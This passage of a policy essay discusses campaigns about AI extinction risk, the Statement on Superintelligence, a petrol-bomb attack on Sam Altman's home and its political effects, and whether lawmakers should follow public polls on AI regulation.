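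Other campaigners talk about extinction directly, and mostly to officials. ControlAI, a British group, asks members of Parliament for private meetings and explains the danger. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. A half-hour meeting gives a legislator time to follow an argument that wouldn't fit in a one-line message to voters. But backing a campaign is much easier than passing a law, and a politician who hears nothing about the subject from voters can drop it without consequences.

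In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A wide range of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Tens of thousands of others signed within days.

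It is hard to call a group like that Luddites or to attribute its views to one political party. The statement also made public consent a separate condition, so even a system that experts thought safe would need it. But the statement didn't name an authority to impose the ban or decide when to lift it, and no leading developer stopped work in response. It showed that people who disagree about nearly everything else could organise around this worry, but it stalled at the fourth step because nobody with authority took it up.

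The two approaches can be combined. NDTV Profit reports that in his victory speech in November, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. His listeners could be both angry at the rich and afraid of AI. The danger for campaigners who fear loss of control is that lawmakers will address only the anger at the rich and think they have dealt with both.

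### Violence against AI leaders

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Groups campaigning for a pause in AI development condemned the attack. Such violence is wrong, and it also gives officials a reason to treat critics of AI as a security problem. The Luddites had much public sympathy, but the government still sent soldiers against them and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

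Better evidence comes from the American civil rights era. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that peaceful protests increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties in the 1960s, while violent ones turned news coverage and public concern towards crime. He estimates that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Those were large protests and riots, so an attack by one man may have a much smaller effect. Opponents of data centres still won nearly everywhere seven months after the attack on Altman's house, perhaps because few voters connected the two.

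It may have affected the leaders themselves more. A chief executive who needs guards at home has less reason to meet angry strangers and may find it easier to believe that the worry comes from fanatics.

### Why officials shouldn't simply follow the polls

Officials shouldn't always do what a majority wants, even if every worry reaches them. Few people have had reason to study how AI systems fail, and the share who seem to fear extinction varies greatly with the wording of the question. Polls also lack the detail needed to write laws. Fiefia's bill and the federal one both apply to developers whose models take more than 10^26 calculations to train, and a poll can't show whether that is the right threshold.

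Majorities can be wrong about technical dangers, too. Worry about irradiated food was one of the few genuine false alarms Hansen and Tickner identified. The public can also worry too little. If people became relaxed about AI while testers were finding dangerous behaviour, hardly anyone who now cites the polls would want officials to follow public opinion. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his effort, and that argument is strongest when the question is technical.

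Whether to take a risk is only partly a technical question. Passengers don't vote on how thick an aircraft's wing should be, but the public has a fair claim to decide how safe flying must be and who pays for accidents. Similarly, engineers are better able to estimate the chance that an AI system escapes control, but they have no special right to decide what chance everyone else should accept. AI experts also disagree widely about the size of the risk, and many of those who know most about the newest systems work for the companies selling them.

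An official who sets public opinion aside because a question is technical needs another way to answer it. Persily suggested testing systems before release and requiring companies to report incidents. Fiefia's bill would have required such reports, but a White House letter opposing it helped to defeat it.
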